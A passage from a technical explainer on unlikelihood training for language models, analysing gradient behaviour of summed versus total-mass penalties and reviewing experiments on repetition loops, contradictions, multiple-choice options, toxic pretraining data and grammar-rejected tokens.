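The logit for "spoons" rises by 0.367 in the first column, where another token is the candidate, and falls by 0.300 in the second, where "spoons" is the candidate. The single-candidate formula describes each column correctly, but no choice of candidate makes it give the average. The regrouping doesn't show the reversal because it leaves the columns separate instead of adding them.

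Jiang and colleagues add the contributions of all the negative candidates. They give the derivative of the unlikelihood term with respect to a candidate's logit as p_c(1 − Σ o_c'), where the sum is over the other candidates. They conclude that this derivative can be positive or negative, and when it is negative, training raises the logit. They therefore argue against token-level unlikelihood training, because it may promote the tokens it is meant to suppress.

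The formula is right, but two qualifications weaken Jiang and colleagues' argument. Like their objection about irrelevant tokens, it leaves out the likelihood term. If "bottles" has probability 0.6 and "spoons" 0.2, the unlikelihood term alone raises the logit of "spoons" by 0.1, but the combined loss at α = 1 lowers it by 0.1. They also give the derivative's range as minus infinity to p_c. The bracket has no lower limit, but p_c multiplies it, and p_c o_c' is at most p_c'. The derivative therefore stays above −1, which limits the upward push on a reversed candidate however confident the model is in the stronger one.

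### Penalising the total probability

The reversal disappears if the loss treats the candidates as one group. Write M for their total probability, Σ p_c, and replace the unlikelihood term by

−log(1 − M).

This is the likelihood loss for the statement "the next token is not on the list". With one candidate, it is the ordinary unlikelihood term. *MPSelectTune* (2026) uses a loss of the same form but defines it with the valid tokens, taking the negative logarithm of their total probability at each position.

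The summed loss equals −log Π(1 − p_c), and the product is the probability of avoiding every candidate only if the candidates occur independently. In the example it is 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. But the model produces exactly one token, and the probability that it is neither "bottles" nor "spoons" is 0.20. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) describe the same mismatch in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*. They observe that logic can express unlikelihood loss as a conjunction of negated statements, each about one token and each true or false, whereas a language model outputs a single distribution over the vocabulary. *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017) defines a more general loss as minus the logarithm of the probability that a sampled output satisfies a constraint. Its formula assumes independent variables, so that probability would be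 0.27 here. The same definition applied to one draw from the softmax gives the total-mass form.

The derivation follows the single-candidate one, with M in place of p_neg. Raising a candidate's logit changes M at the rate p_c(1 − p_c) − Σ p_c p_c', summed over the other candidates, which equals p_c(1 − M). Raising the logit of a token j outside the list changes M at the rate −p_j M. Multiplying by 1/(1 − M) and reversing the sign gives the update direction of the penalty:

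- −p_c for every candidate,
- +p_j M/(1 − M) for every token outside the list, including the ground truth.

No candidate's update depends on any other candidate. Adding the likelihood term makes the update to each candidate's logit −(1 + α)p_c, so every candidate's logit falls, whatever α is. In effect, the model now moves towards its own distribution with all the candidates removed at once.

Zhang (2026), in *Structural Automata for Neural Semantic Parsing*, gives these derivatives for a loss that penalises structurally invalid tokens, and proves that the absolute values of the logit gradient sum to 2M. The candidates contribute Σ p_c = M. The tokens outside the list have total probability 1 − M, so they contribute (1 − M) × M/(1 − M) = M. The gradient is therefore bounded, and it approaches zero as the candidates' total probability does. Zhang says the loss follows the "aggregate form"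 of Welleck and colleagues, but their formula sums a separate logarithm for each candidate, so the two losses have different gradients whenever at least two candidates have non-zero probability.

In the example M is 0.8 and M/(1 − M) is 4. With α = 1:

| Token | Update, summed form | Update, total-mass form | Probability before | After one full step, summed | After one full step, total-mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
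| tablets (ground truth) | +1.217 | +1.450 | 0.15 | 0.596 | 0.672 |
| bottles (candidate) | −1.322 | −1.400 | 0.70 | 0.219 | 0.181 |
| spoons (candidate) | +0.033 | −0.200 | 0.10 | 0.122 | 0.086 |
| pills | +0.072 | +0.150 | 0.05 | 0.063 | 0.061 |

The penalty's own updates are +0.6, −0.7, −0.1 and +0.2, whose absolute values add up to 1.6, or twice M.

Even here, with a step one tenth as large, the probability of "spoons" rises from 0.100 to 0.105 although its logit falls. A small enough step on the total-mass penalty alone is guaranteed to lower M, because the penalty depends only on M and increases with it.

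### Long lists of weak candidates

The two forms also differ when no sign reverses. Suppose a position has 100 candidates with a probability of 0.006 each, so that M is 0.6. Under the summed form, each candidate's own penalty lowers its logit by 0.006, but the penalties on the other 99 raise it by about 0.0036, cancelling about 60 percent of the reduction. The total-mass form lowers each candidate's logit by the full 0.006.

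*Learning with Multiple Complementary Labels* (Feng, Kaneko and colleagues, 2019) makes a related point about classifiers trained only on labels known to be wrong. If eight of ten labels are wrong, the full set leaves two possibilities, one of them correct. Splitting it into eight separate statements leaves nine possibilities each time, which the paper says dilutes the supervision. One of the paper's losses, LOG, is exactly the total-mass form. Forward, one of the methods applied to the split labels, closely approximates the summed form, because its loss reduces to −log(1 − p_c) plus a constant if it assumes that wrong labels are drawn uniformly, as they were in these experiments.

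LOG had the higher average accuracy in all ten comparisons on the image and newsgroup data when the splitting took place within each batch. The margin was large for a linear model on newsgroup posts (84.1 against 72.0 percent) and moderate for a ResNet image classifier on CIFAR-10 (75.4 against 72.2 percent). In half of the comparisons it was under 0.6 points. These classifiers were trained without correct labels and had at most 20 classes, whereas a language model is trained with the correct token at every position, so the advantage may well be smaller in unlikelihood training.

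The value of a stronger penalty also depends on the candidate list. With α = 1, the total-mass form raises the logits of all unmarked tokens once M is above 0.5, while the summed form does so only once the candidates' odds add up to more than 1. For the 100 weak candidates, the odds add up to about 0.60, so the logits of unmarked tokens fall under the summed form and rise under the total-mass form. The total-mass form is better if the list consists of real errors. If the list contains every earlier word in the context, most of them harmless, the cancellation in the summed form limits the damage to the model.

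## Penalising repetition

Welleck and colleagues tried two sets of negative candidates to reduce repetition. Token-level training used every earlier word in the context, while sequence-level training used only the words that the model itself had repeated. The repeated words worked better, and a short period of training on them was enough.

### The measure

Their main measure, seq-rep-4, is the share of duplicates among the runs of four consecutive words in a continuation:

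seq-rep-4 = 1 − (number of distinct 4-grams) / (total number of 4-grams).

A continuation of 100 words contains 97 4-grams. If it is one five-word sentence written twenty times, only five of those 4-grams are distinct, and the score is 1 − 5/97, or about 0.95. A continuation with no repeated 4-gram scores zero.

The experiments used Wikitext-103 and the 16-layer Transformer. The model read 50 words of an article it had not seen and wrote the next 100. With ordinary likelihood training and greedy decoding, its repetition score on the test set was 0.442, compared with 0.006 for human text. (The 43 and 0.5 percent given earlier come from the validation set.) Welleck and colleagues also used beam search, which keeps the ten most probable partial continuations at each step instead of one. This raised the ordinary model's score to 0.523.

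### Penalising every earlier word

Token-level training lowered the greedy score to 0.283. On human-written text, it also reduced the share of the model's top predictions that repeated a recent word from 62.7 to 57.7 percent. Of the words people actually wrote, 48.7 percent were such repeats. Most of the drop came from wrong repeats, which fell from 35.2 to 31.1 percent of predictions. By subtraction, correct repeats fell only from 27.5 to 26.6 percent.

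The candidate list nevertheless has a built-in flaw. About half of all words in human text have already occurred among the previous 128, so a word that is a candidate at one position is often the right word a little later. A short derivation gives the size of the resulting bias. Suppose that, in contexts of a certain kind, an earlier word such as a character's name comes next in a fraction q of cases, and that no other candidate has any appreciable probability. When the name does come next, it is the ground-truth token, and the update direction of its logit is 1 − p. In all other cases it is a candidate, and the update direction is −(1 + α)p. The average update is zero when

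p/(1 − p) = [1/(1 + α)] · q/(1 − q).

Training therefore brings the odds of the name to its true odds divided by 1 + α. With α = 1, a name that should have a probability of 0.3 gets 0.18, and one that should have 0.6 gets 0.43. More data does not remove this bias. The bias helps if the model would otherwise predict too many repeats, and it makes greedy decoding less likely to pick a common word again. But it weakens the argument that unlikelihood training, unlike sampling, repairs the model's faulty probabilities, because the penalty would distort correct ones too. Perplexity rose by 5 percent in this experiment, from 25.64 to 26.91, as this distortion would lead one to expect.

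The list is less informative in long contexts because it includes most common English words, whether they last occurred five words ago or a thousand.

One remedy is to penalise fewer tokens. *Multi-level Adaptive Contrastive Learning for Knowledge Internalization in Dialogue Generation* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) studies chatbots that are given a passage of background knowledge and tend to copy it. In one such model, T5-base, 73 percent of replies copied at least 16 consecutive tokens from the passage, compared with 7 percent of human replies. Penalising every token of the passage would have discouraged the chatbot from using the knowledge at all. Yang and colleagues instead penalised only the passage token to which the model gave the highest probability, and they report that this worked better than choosing one at random or in proportion to its probability. They also multiplied the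 penalty by cos((1 − p_c)π) + 1, where p_c is the probability of the penalised token, so that the multiplier rises from 0 for an improbable token to 2 for a near-certain one. Penalising only one token per position has the further advantage that no other penalty can raise its logit.

### Penalising the model's own repeats

The sequence-level procedure finds its candidates in text that the model has just written:

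1. Take a 50-word prefix from the training text.
2. Have the model continue it for 100 words with greedy decoding.
3. Mark every word in the continuation that belongs to an n-gram that has already occurred.
4. Apply the unlikelihood term at the marked positions, with the marked word as the only candidate.

One of the ordinary model's continuations repeated "We're going to crash" until the end. The procedure penalises the words in every occurrence after the first. Words outside a repeated n-gram add nothing to the loss.

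Generated text has no ground-truth token, so only the unlikelihood term acts at these positions. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable word, so the candidate is the most probable word at its position. As the analysis of a single candidate showed, a small step then raises the probability of every other word, most of all the model's second choice, whether or not that word is a good one. The procedure relies on ordinary training to keep good words probable. Each update uses the sequence-level loss with probability one half, and the model's original training loss otherwise.

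Welleck and colleagues applied 1,500 such updates to the likelihood-trained model and to the one with token-level training. The original training had taken up to 150,000. On the test set, the four variants compare as follows:

| Training | seq-rep-4, greedy | seq-rep-4, beam | Distinct words, greedy | Distinct words, beam | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 0.442 | 0.523 | 10,800 | 9,500 | 25.64 |
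| Token-level | 0.283 | 0.336 | 13,200 | 11,700 | 26.91 |
| Sequence-level | 0.137 | 0.019 | 13,100 | 18,300 | 25.42 |
| Both | 0.058 | 0.013 | 15,400 | 19,100 | 26.72 |
| Human text | 0.006 | 0.006 | 19,800 | 19,800 | – |

Sequence-level training alone reduced repetition in generated text far more than token-level training did, without raising perplexity. Sequence-level training had little effect on predictions for human-written text, where 60.9 percent of the top predictions were still repeats. A model can therefore stop looping while remaining almost as likely to repeat single words.

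The paper's headline figure, a 97 percent reduction in repeated 4-grams, compares the best model under beam search (0.013) with the ordinary model under greedy decoding (0.442). The reduction is 87 percent when both models use greedy decoding and 98 percent when both use beam search.

Some of this improvement is unsurprising, since the training penalised almost exactly what seq-rep-4 counts. The measure also misses looser kinds of repetition. For example, the ordinary model continued a passage about a basketball player with a series of sentences that each gave a date and then an award. The model with both kinds of training did much the same with different awards, but scored 0.064 instead of 0.277.

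Nucleus sampling, which draws the next word from the smallest set of words whose total probability reaches a chosen threshold, also reduces repetition. With a threshold of 0.9, the ordinary model had a repetition score of 0.015. The model with both kinds of training scored 0.0007 and used 32,400 distinct words, overshooting the human figures of 0.006 and 19,800. The penalty was more useful with a threshold of 0.3, which stays closer to greedy decoding. At that threshold, the ordinary model scored 0.273 and the model with both kinds of training scored 0.004.

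### The cost to GPT-2

Welleck and colleagues also applied the sequence-level procedure to GPT-2 medium, a pre-trained model:

| Model | seq-rep-4, greedy | Perplexity | Accuracy of top prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 as released | 0.506 | 20.75 | 43.0% |
| Fine-tuned on likelihood | 0.460 | 15.82 | 46.4% |
| Fine-tuned with sequence-level unlikelihood | 0.042 | 18.49 | 44.4% |

They write that the fine-tuning maintained the quality of the model. That is true compared with GPT-2 as released, which had not been fine-tuned on these articles, but perplexity was 17 percent higher than for the model fine-tuned on them with the likelihood loss. The penalty may not have caused all of this difference, because only about half of the penalised model's 10,000 updates used the likelihood loss, and the likelihood model was the checkpoint with the lowest validation perplexity.

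Perplexity did not worsen in a later experiment. In *Implicit Unlikelihood Training*, Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin (2021) fine-tuned a GPT-2 model of the same size on the same articles and measured a test perplexity of 13.27 with sequence-level unlikelihood and 13.83 with likelihood alone. The earlier GPT-2 result is therefore a reason to measure perplexity after such training, but not to expect it to worsen by 17 percent.

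### Human comparisons

To test whether people preferred the less repetitive text, Welleck and colleagues showed crowdworkers a prefix with two continuations and asked which was more natural. They repeated two of the comparisons with a few language researchers. All models used beam search except the one with nucleus sampling. "Beam blocking" means beam search that is barred from producing the same 4-gram twice.

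| First | Second | Judges | Preferred the first | Significant at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level | Likelihood only | Crowdworkers | 57% (17 of 30) | No |
| Sequence-level | Likelihood only | Crowdworkers | 71% (41 of 58) | Yes |
| Both | Likelihood only | Crowdworkers | 82% (41 of 50) | Yes |
| Both | Token-level | Crowdworkers | 75% (56 of 75) | Yes |
| Both | Sequence-level | Crowdworkers | 59% (38 of 65) | No |
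| Both | Likelihood with nucleus sampling | Crowdworkers | 59% (47 of 80) | No |
| Both | Likelihood with nucleus sampling | Researchers | 83% (30 of 36) | Yes |
| Both | Likelihood with beam blocking | Crowdworkers | 60% (50 of 84) | No |
| Both | Likelihood with beam blocking | Researchers | 74% (25 of 34) | Yes |

Evaluators clearly preferred the unlikelihood-trained model to the ordinary model under beam search, but the ordinary model repeats itself more than half the time. The comparisons with sampling and blocking matter more in practice, and in those only the researchers showed a significant preference. Crowdworkers' answers counted only if they preferred human text to the ordinary model's greedy output in two test questions, which probably favoured people who notice repetition.

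These results also do not show that adding token-level training to sequence-level training is worthwhile. A direct comparison of the two models found no significant difference. Against human text, the model with only sequence-level training tied at 30 votes each, while the model with both lost by 46 votes to 26.

### Do the exact candidates matter?

In another test, Welleck and colleagues ignored repetition when choosing candidates. They penalised a random 10 or 90 percent of the words in each generated continuation and otherwise kept the sequence-level procedure as it was. On the validation set, starting from the likelihood-trained model, they found:

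| Words penalised | seq-rep-4, greedy | seq-rep-4, beam | Distinct words, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.429 | 0.495 | 10,600 |
| Random 10% | 0.253 | 0.274 | 9,900 |
| Random 90% | 0.434 | 0.231 | 5,300 |
| Repeated n-grams | 0.130 | 0.018 | 12,700 |

Under greedy decoding, penalising a random tenth of the words achieved about 60 percent of the improvement that penalising repeated n-grams did. The loss concentrates on repeats even when the candidates are random. When over 40 percent of the 4-grams in a continuation are duplicates, a random word has a good chance of belonging to one. The unlikelihood term also lowers a candidate's logit in proportion to its probability, and words inside a loop tend to have very high probabilities.

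With 90 percent penalised, greedy decoding repeated as much as before, and the model used half as many distinct words. The model that already had token-level training did even worse, with its repetition score under greedy decoding rising from 0.274 to 0.423. Welleck and colleagues leave the reason to future work. A rough choice of candidates can be good enough if it is sparse, but a precise choice worked much better, and penalising nearly everything did not help greedy decoding.

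### Rewarding text that does not repeat

The sequence-level procedure requires a rule that marks individual tokens. For some faults, such as a toxic tone, there may be only a score for the whole text. Lagutin and colleagues proposed reinforcement learning for such cases and tested it on repetition. The model continues a batch of prefixes greedily, and each continuation receives a reward of 1 − seq-rep-4. Training then raises the log-probability of every token in continuations with above-average rewards and lowers it in those with below-average rewards. Their full method, implicit unlikelihood training, alternates these updates with likelihood updates and sequence-level unlikelihood updates.

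The reward and the unlikelihood term act on different parts of a loop. If a continuation's reward is d below average, the reward update lowers the logit of a generated token in proportion to d(1 − p), where p is the token's probability. That is close to zero when p is 0.99, whereas the unlikelihood term lowers that token's logit at nearly full strength. The reward therefore has most of its effect where the model's predictions are still uncertain, usually near the start of the loop.

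The combination beat either part alone. With the small GPT-2 model and equal shares of each kind of update, seq-rep-4 under greedy decoding was 0.056 for sequence-level unlikelihood, 0.032 for the reward without unlikelihood, and between 0.005 and 0.009 for the full method, depending on its settings. Perplexity stayed about the same. With the medium model, the score fell from 0.024 to between 0.011 and 0.013. The scores for unlikelihood alone varied a good deal over five runs of the small model, with a standard deviation of 0.033. Under nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.9, the advantage disappeared because every method scored about 0.007.

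The method worked less well with sampled instead of greedy continuations, and with a separate reward for each token. Proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement learning algorithm, made perplexity unstable. Lagutin and colleagues did not test toxicity, so their experiments support the method only for repetition, which a simple rule can also detect.

### Repetition loops in current models

In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) say that repetition became less of a problem with larger models and better instruction data, then returned with reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. They counted a response as looping if the same 30-token sequence occurred at least 20 times. On problems from a school mathematics contest, with greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30 percent of its responses. QwQ-32B, the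 larger model whose outputs it had learned from, looped in 4 percent. Sampling more randomly removed most loops, but the small model's responses remained much longer than QwQ-32B's.

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) designed 700 problems, such as long divisions and logical paradoxes, to provoke loops. Open reasoning models looped on 15 to 62 percent of them, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 looped on about 5 to 7 percent. Those two did not loop at all on ordinary contest problems. Newer models have replaced both, so these figures may overstate how often the most capable current models loop.

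Pipis and colleagues attribute many loops to a model's failure to learn the next useful step. Suppose the teacher takes the right step in a proof 70 percent of the time and restates a known fact 30 percent of the time. A student that cannot distinguish the right step from four others spreads the 70 percent over all five, at 14 percent each. Restating the fact is now the most probable action, so greedy decoding chooses it repeatedly. An unlikelihood penalty on the restatement would break this loop, but it would raise the probability of all five steps equally, so the right step would still be no more probable than the other four.

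In *Learning When to Continue and When to Stop*, He, Yi and colleagues (2026) used unlikelihood training against repetition loops. They trained Qwen3 models on mathematics by self-distillation, in which a copy of the model that can see the reference solution acts as the teacher. Some of the trained models' responses repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. To prevent this, they collected responses from the original model in advance and looked for segments that occurred at least three times. They then applied the unlikelihood term to up to 256 tokens of the third occurrence, with everything before it as context.

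For the 1.7-billion-parameter model, this reduced the share of responses that hit the length limit from 7.55 to 2.92 percent. Accuracy on three contests barely improved, from 22.99 to 23.66 percent. A separate loss that taught the model when to stop and when to go on raised accuracy to 26.34 percent. Combining the two losses raised it to 27.82 percent, but 4.77 percent of responses then hit the limit. Results again depended on the choice of candidates. In another test, He and colleagues took the repeated segments from a model that had already been through self-distillation, whose loops were presumably closer to those they wanted to prevent. With these segments, the combined method hit the limit in 3.50 percent of responses and accuracy rose to 28.38 percent.

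The older token-level form has done less well on recent models. *FOCUS & RePAIR* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) used it as a baseline for Llama models with a quarter of their width removed, and counted outputs in which a single repeated phrase made up at least 30 percent of the text. Penalising earlier tokens reduced the share of such outputs from 7.3 to 5.4 percent for one model, but increased it from 1.1 to 1.5 percent for another and from 2.0 to 3.1 percent for a third. All three models repeated less when trained with the paper's own losses.

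Lee and colleagues also found that changing the start of a loop often prevents the repetition. They replaced only the first two tokens of each loop in the unpruned model's text with other probable tokens and let the model continue. The share of repetitive outputs under greedy decoding fell from 26.6 to 10.8 percent. Deep inside a loop, the repeated tokens have probabilities close to 1, and an unlikelihood step lowers such probabilities only slowly, so penalties near the start are probably more effective.

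Developers of released models have mostly turned to preference training, which teaches a model to favour one output over another. Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization* (July 2026) applies it only to the token that begins a loop. The company reports that loops fell from 10.2 to 1.4 percent of responses in one of its own models and from 22.9 to 1 percent in Qwen3.5-4B. *Jais 3* (2026), the technical report on a family of Arabic-centred models with 0.9 to 375 billion parameters, reports an average drop from 13.8 to 1.2 percent with the same method. Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking* describes an earlier approach that combined preference training with a repetition penalty in reinforcement learning and reduced loops from 15.7 to 0.4 percent. *DeLoop* (2026) uses preference training to discourage agents from repeating the same action. None of these results comes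 from a direct comparison with sequence-level unlikelihood, so they don't show that unlikelihood would have done worse.

A penalty applied at generation time is an alternative to any such training, and it doesn't change the weights. *Reasoning Again with a Quarter of the Experts* (2026) tested a presence penalty on a pruned reasoning model. This penalty lowers the score of every token that has occurred within a recent window. The model solved 86 development problems with the penalty and 71 without it. The test needed a long window, of 20,480 tokens, because many of the repeated blocks were longer than the server's default window of 64 tokens.

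## Penalising labelled errors and rule violations

A simple rule can find repeats by comparing a text with itself. Most other faults, such as a contradiction, an insult or a security hole in a program, have to be labelled by people, a classifier or a checking program. The label usually covers a whole sentence, a line of code or a finished answer, whereas the unlikelihood term acts on single tokens. The easiest way to apply such a label to tokens, used in several of the best-known experiments, is to make every token of the bad text a negative candidate at its own position.

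### One label, many tokens

Suppose a reviewer marks the sentence "For the headache take two bottles with a glass of water" as dangerous. Only "bottles" makes it dangerous, but the loss also makes "of" less likely after "a glass".

A short derivation gives the size of the damage. Suppose that "of" always follows "a glass", that a share b of the training sentences carry a bad label, and that the model cannot tell from the context which ones. In a good sentence, the likelihood term moves the logit of "of" by 1 − p. In a bad sentence, there is no correct token to raise, so only the unlikelihood term acts, and it moves the logit by −αp. The average update is zero when

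p = (1 − b)/(1 − b + αb).

With α = 1, this is 1 − b. If a quarter of the sentences are bad, a word that should have probability 1 settles at 0.75.

The problem is worse when the context already shows that the sentence is faulty. In this data, everything after "take two bottles" comes from bad sentences, so the penalty is the only direct training signal there. It pushes the probability of each observed continuation towards zero without teaching the model a sensible alternative. This does little harm if the model never writes "bottles" itself, but a user's prompt may contain the word.

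### Contradictions, copying and overused words

Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, applied the loss to chatbots. To reduce contradictions, they used pairs of sentences in which the second follows from the first, is neutral towards it or contradicts it. They trained a Transformer with the likelihood term on the sentences that follow or are neutral, and with the unlikelihood term on every token of about 110,000 contradicting sentences.

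| Measure | Likelihood baseline | With unlikelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of replies that follow from the first sentence | 8.5 | 9.1 |
| Perplexity of neutral replies | 36.7 | 39.4 |
| Perplexity of contradicting replies | 12.5 | 248.9 |
| Neutral reply ranked above a contradicting one | 18% | 78% |
| Perplexity on ordinary dialogue | 11.4 | 11.9 |

The baseline favoured contradictions over neutral replies, probably because a contradiction reuses most of the words it contradicts. The baseline had not trained on these sentence pairs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the penalty. But acceptable replies also became slightly less probable in the penalised model, so its better ranking must come from the steep fall in the probability of contradictions. The effect was smaller with full dialogues as context. The perplexity of contradictions rose from 35.9 to 63.5, and the model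 ranked the neutral reply first in 70 percent of cases instead of 37. The researchers supplied the sentences in these tests, so the results don't show how often the model's own replies contain contradictions.

The model learned more than a list of bad words. The perplexity of "I love running" rose from 25.5 to 226.9 for a speaker who does not like running, and fell from 26.2 to 3.1 for one who does.

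Another example suggests that training also lowered the probability of harmless words. The first speaker mentions 12 years in real estate, and the contradicting reply repeats the sentence almost word for word, with "fifteen" in place of "12". The reply's perplexity rose from 3.1 to 17.6, which over roughly 18 tokens is a fall of about 31 in total log-probability. If all of that fall had come from "fifteen", the word's probability would have dropped by a factor of more than ten trillion. The unlikelihood term can hardly do that, because its effect weakens as the token's probability falls. Most of the fall must have come from correct words such as "estate" and "time".

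To reduce copying, Li and colleagues penalised words in the model's own replies that belonged to an n-gram from the context. On a task that gives the chatbot a passage of background knowledge, this cut the share of copied n-grams from 44 to 23 percent, compared with 16 percent for people, but raised repetition within replies from 1.4 to 3.7 percent. Penalising both copying and repetition gave 31 percent copying and 0.9 percent repetition.

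For overused words, every generated word was a candidate, with a weight that depended on how far the model's use of it exceeded people's. If a word makes up 3 percent of the model's output and 2 percent of human text, the weight is 0.03 × log(0.03/0.02), or about 0.012. Weights this small explain why Li and colleagues tried values of α up to 1,000. At 1,000, the most frequent words fell from 49 to 40 percent of the output, matching human use, but perplexity rose from 11.4 to 14.4. The rarest words rose only from 6.8 to 7.3 percent, compared with 10 percent in human text. Moderately common words overshot the human share, as expected from a penalty that shifts probability to tokens that already have some.

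### Wrong answer options

Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, used unlikelihood to teach a model multiple-choice tasks with 20 to 70 examples per task. Their recipe, T-Few, trains a small set of parameters added to the language model T0. At test time, the model picks the answer option it scores as most probable. Likelihood training raises only the probability of the right option, so Liu and colleagues added an unlikelihood term averaged over all tokens of all wrong options.

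They also added a length-normalised loss, which computes the average log-probability per token of each option and trains the right option to score higher than the others. With 11 billion parameters, the full recipe reached 72.4 percent accuracy, and removing both extra losses lowered this to 68.3. Those 4.1 points belong to the two losses together. A separate test on the 3-billion-parameter T0, with all parameters trained, pulls them apart:

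| Losses added to the likelihood term | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 60.7% |
| Unlikelihood | 62.7% |
| Length-normalised | 63.25% |
| Both | 63.3% |

The paper's text attributes the 62.7 to the length-normalised loss, but its detailed tables list it under unlikelihood. Unlikelihood helped on its own but added almost nothing to the length-normalised loss. With T-Few's small set of added parameters, each loss alone reached about 64.1 percent and both together reached 64.6. Results on single datasets often varied by several points between training samples and prompts, so a half-point gain is weak evidence that combining the losses helps.

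The length-normalised loss handles words shared between options better than unlikelihood does. If all options have the same length and begin with "The", the upward push on "The" from the right option exactly cancels the downward push from the wrong ones, because the gradient weights on the options' scores sum to zero. Unlikelihood penalises "The" in every wrong option. Both losses also penalise harmless words in wrong options after the point where the options diverge. Unlikelihood also requires processing every wrong option during training, and Liu and colleagues switched it off for a task with 77 possible answers because it used too much memory.

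### Undesired content in pretraining

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, ran the broadest of these early comparisons. They pretrained models of GPT-2's smallest size, with 124 million parameters, on 3.3 billion tokens and tried to prevent three faults: toxic language, personal information such as email addresses, and violations of PEP8, the style guide for Python. A classifier or a rule-based checker scored each sentence or line of code. Besides ordinary likelihood training, they compared five methods:

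- Unlikelihood applied the likelihood term to segments on the good side of a threshold and the unlikelihood term to every token of the rest.
- Filtering dropped the worst documents.
- Conditional training put a marker for "good" or "bad" before each segment, trained on everything with the likelihood term, and generated text after the "good" marker.
- Two reward-weighted methods multiplied the likelihood term by a factor that grows with the score.

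Conditional training produced the least toxic text and the least personal information, with filtering second on both. On code style, filtering came first and conditional training second. Unlikelihood was therefore third at best on every task.

| Task | Undesired content under unlikelihood | Response to hostile prompts | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Much lower | Most robust method | Very low accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage; 68.8 on language understanding, against 72.1 for likelihood |
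| Personal information | Slightly lower | Least robust method | Similar to likelihood on both tests (72.9 against 72.1 on the second) |
| Code style | Slightly lower | More robust than likelihood | Lowest score of all methods on programming problems |

Korbak and colleagues had another model search for prompts that would draw out toxic replies. The worst prompt gave an average toxicity score of 0.96 with the likelihood model, 0.16 with conditional training and 0.008 with unlikelihood. This fits the derivation above, because training had mostly penalised whatever followed an offensive opening, so few offensive continuations remained probable. The low capability scores suggest that good continuations became less probable too.

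The threshold probably made this worse. It is listed as 0.00078 for toxicity, and presumably applies to the classifier's probability that a sentence is toxic. If so, the loss penalised every word in some sentences that the classifier rated more than 99.9 percent likely to be harmless.

The same loss did little about personal information, possibly because a phone number has no single bad token. Penalising the digit 7 raises the probability of the other nine digits, so the model writes a different phone number. A penalty on one token can't teach a model to avoid a whole category unless every member of that category is on the candidate list.

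Conditional training avoids having to decide which words in a bad sentence are at fault. It adds the label to the context, and the model still learns from the harmless words as correct examples of how sentences continue.

### Tokens that a program rejects

Those three experiments are old and used models far smaller than current ones. Later methods still train on bad outputs but try to penalise only the tokens at fault. For some rules, a program can identify those tokens exactly, because it can check each possible next token separately. Zhang, whose loss on the candidates' total probability was described earlier, tested this in semantic parsing, which turns a sentence into a formal representation of its meaning.

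In the notation Zhang used, "Tom shook everybody's hands" becomes a list of concepts connected by numbered references. "Agent −2" after the concept for shaking means that the agent is the concept two places back, which is Tom. "Patient +2" means that the thing shaken is the concept two places ahead, so that concept must appear later in the output. An automaton, a program that reads the output token by token, keeps track of the concepts so far, the forward references whose concepts haven't appeared yet, and several other conditions. It rejects a backward reference to a concept that doesn't exist, and it rejects the end of the output if the concept for a forward reference is still missing.

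The training procedure works as follows at each position:

1. Give the model the correct output up to that position.
2. Take its 32 most probable next tokens.
3. Mark those that the automaton rejects. The ground-truth token always passes.
4. Add the penalty on their total probability to the likelihood term, with α = 1.

Zhang fine-tuned Qwen3.5-0.8B, a language model with 0.8 billion parameters, on 600, 1,256 or 9,057 sentences, each paired with its correct graph. The score measures an output's overlap with the correct graph on a scale from 0 to 100, and invalid outputs score 0.

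| Training graphs | Lead of the penalised model after 10% of training (development set) | Final difference (test set) |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 3.6 | +0.74 on average over five seeds |
| 1,256 | 11.0 | +0.87 in one run |
| 9,057 | 3.9 | +0.33 in one run |

The early lead reflects real progress, since all six penalised runs with the two smaller training sets reached the final score and validity of ordinary training in 35 to 50 percent of the steps. The final gain is much less certain. With 600 graphs, it ranged from −4.15 to +5.01 across the five seeds, so the average of 0.74 is hard to distinguish from zero. At the two larger sizes, penalised training scored slightly higher than ordinary training on the test set but slightly lower on the development set.

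The penalised model's lead fades because ordinary training soon lowers the probability of rejected tokens too. With 600 graphs and no penalty, the probability on rejected tokens fell from about 14 percent to below 2 percent in the first sixth of training, and it ended between 0.05 and 0.09 percent. The penalised model ended near 0.04 percent. At α = 1 the penalty only doubles the likelihood term's downward push on each rejected token. That push shrinks as the token's probability falls, so the penalty soon adds little.

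Blocking rejected tokens during generation was far more effective. It raised the test score of the ordinary model trained on 600 graphs from 61.2 to 75.2. With blocking, models trained with the penalty scored 0.58 points lower on average than those trained without it.

When Zhang sampled outputs from the parser trained on 600 graphs, 55 percent were invalid, far more than the per-position figures suggest. If the model gives rejected tokens at most 0.09 percent probability at each position, fewer than 4 percent of 40-token outputs should contain one. But the 0.09 percent figure comes from positions where all the preceding tokens are correct. When the model generates, its own earlier mistakes become part of the context, and the penalty was never applied to such contexts in training. Applying the automaton to outputs that the model generates during training would extend the penalty to them,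 much as sequence-level training does for repetition.

Even an exact rule can flag the wrong token. When an output ends with an unresolved forward reference, the automaton rejects the end marker, although the mistake may have been the reference itself, many tokens earlier. With 600 training graphs, unresolved references were the first failure in 46 of 267 invalid development outputs.

### Code, facts and tool calls

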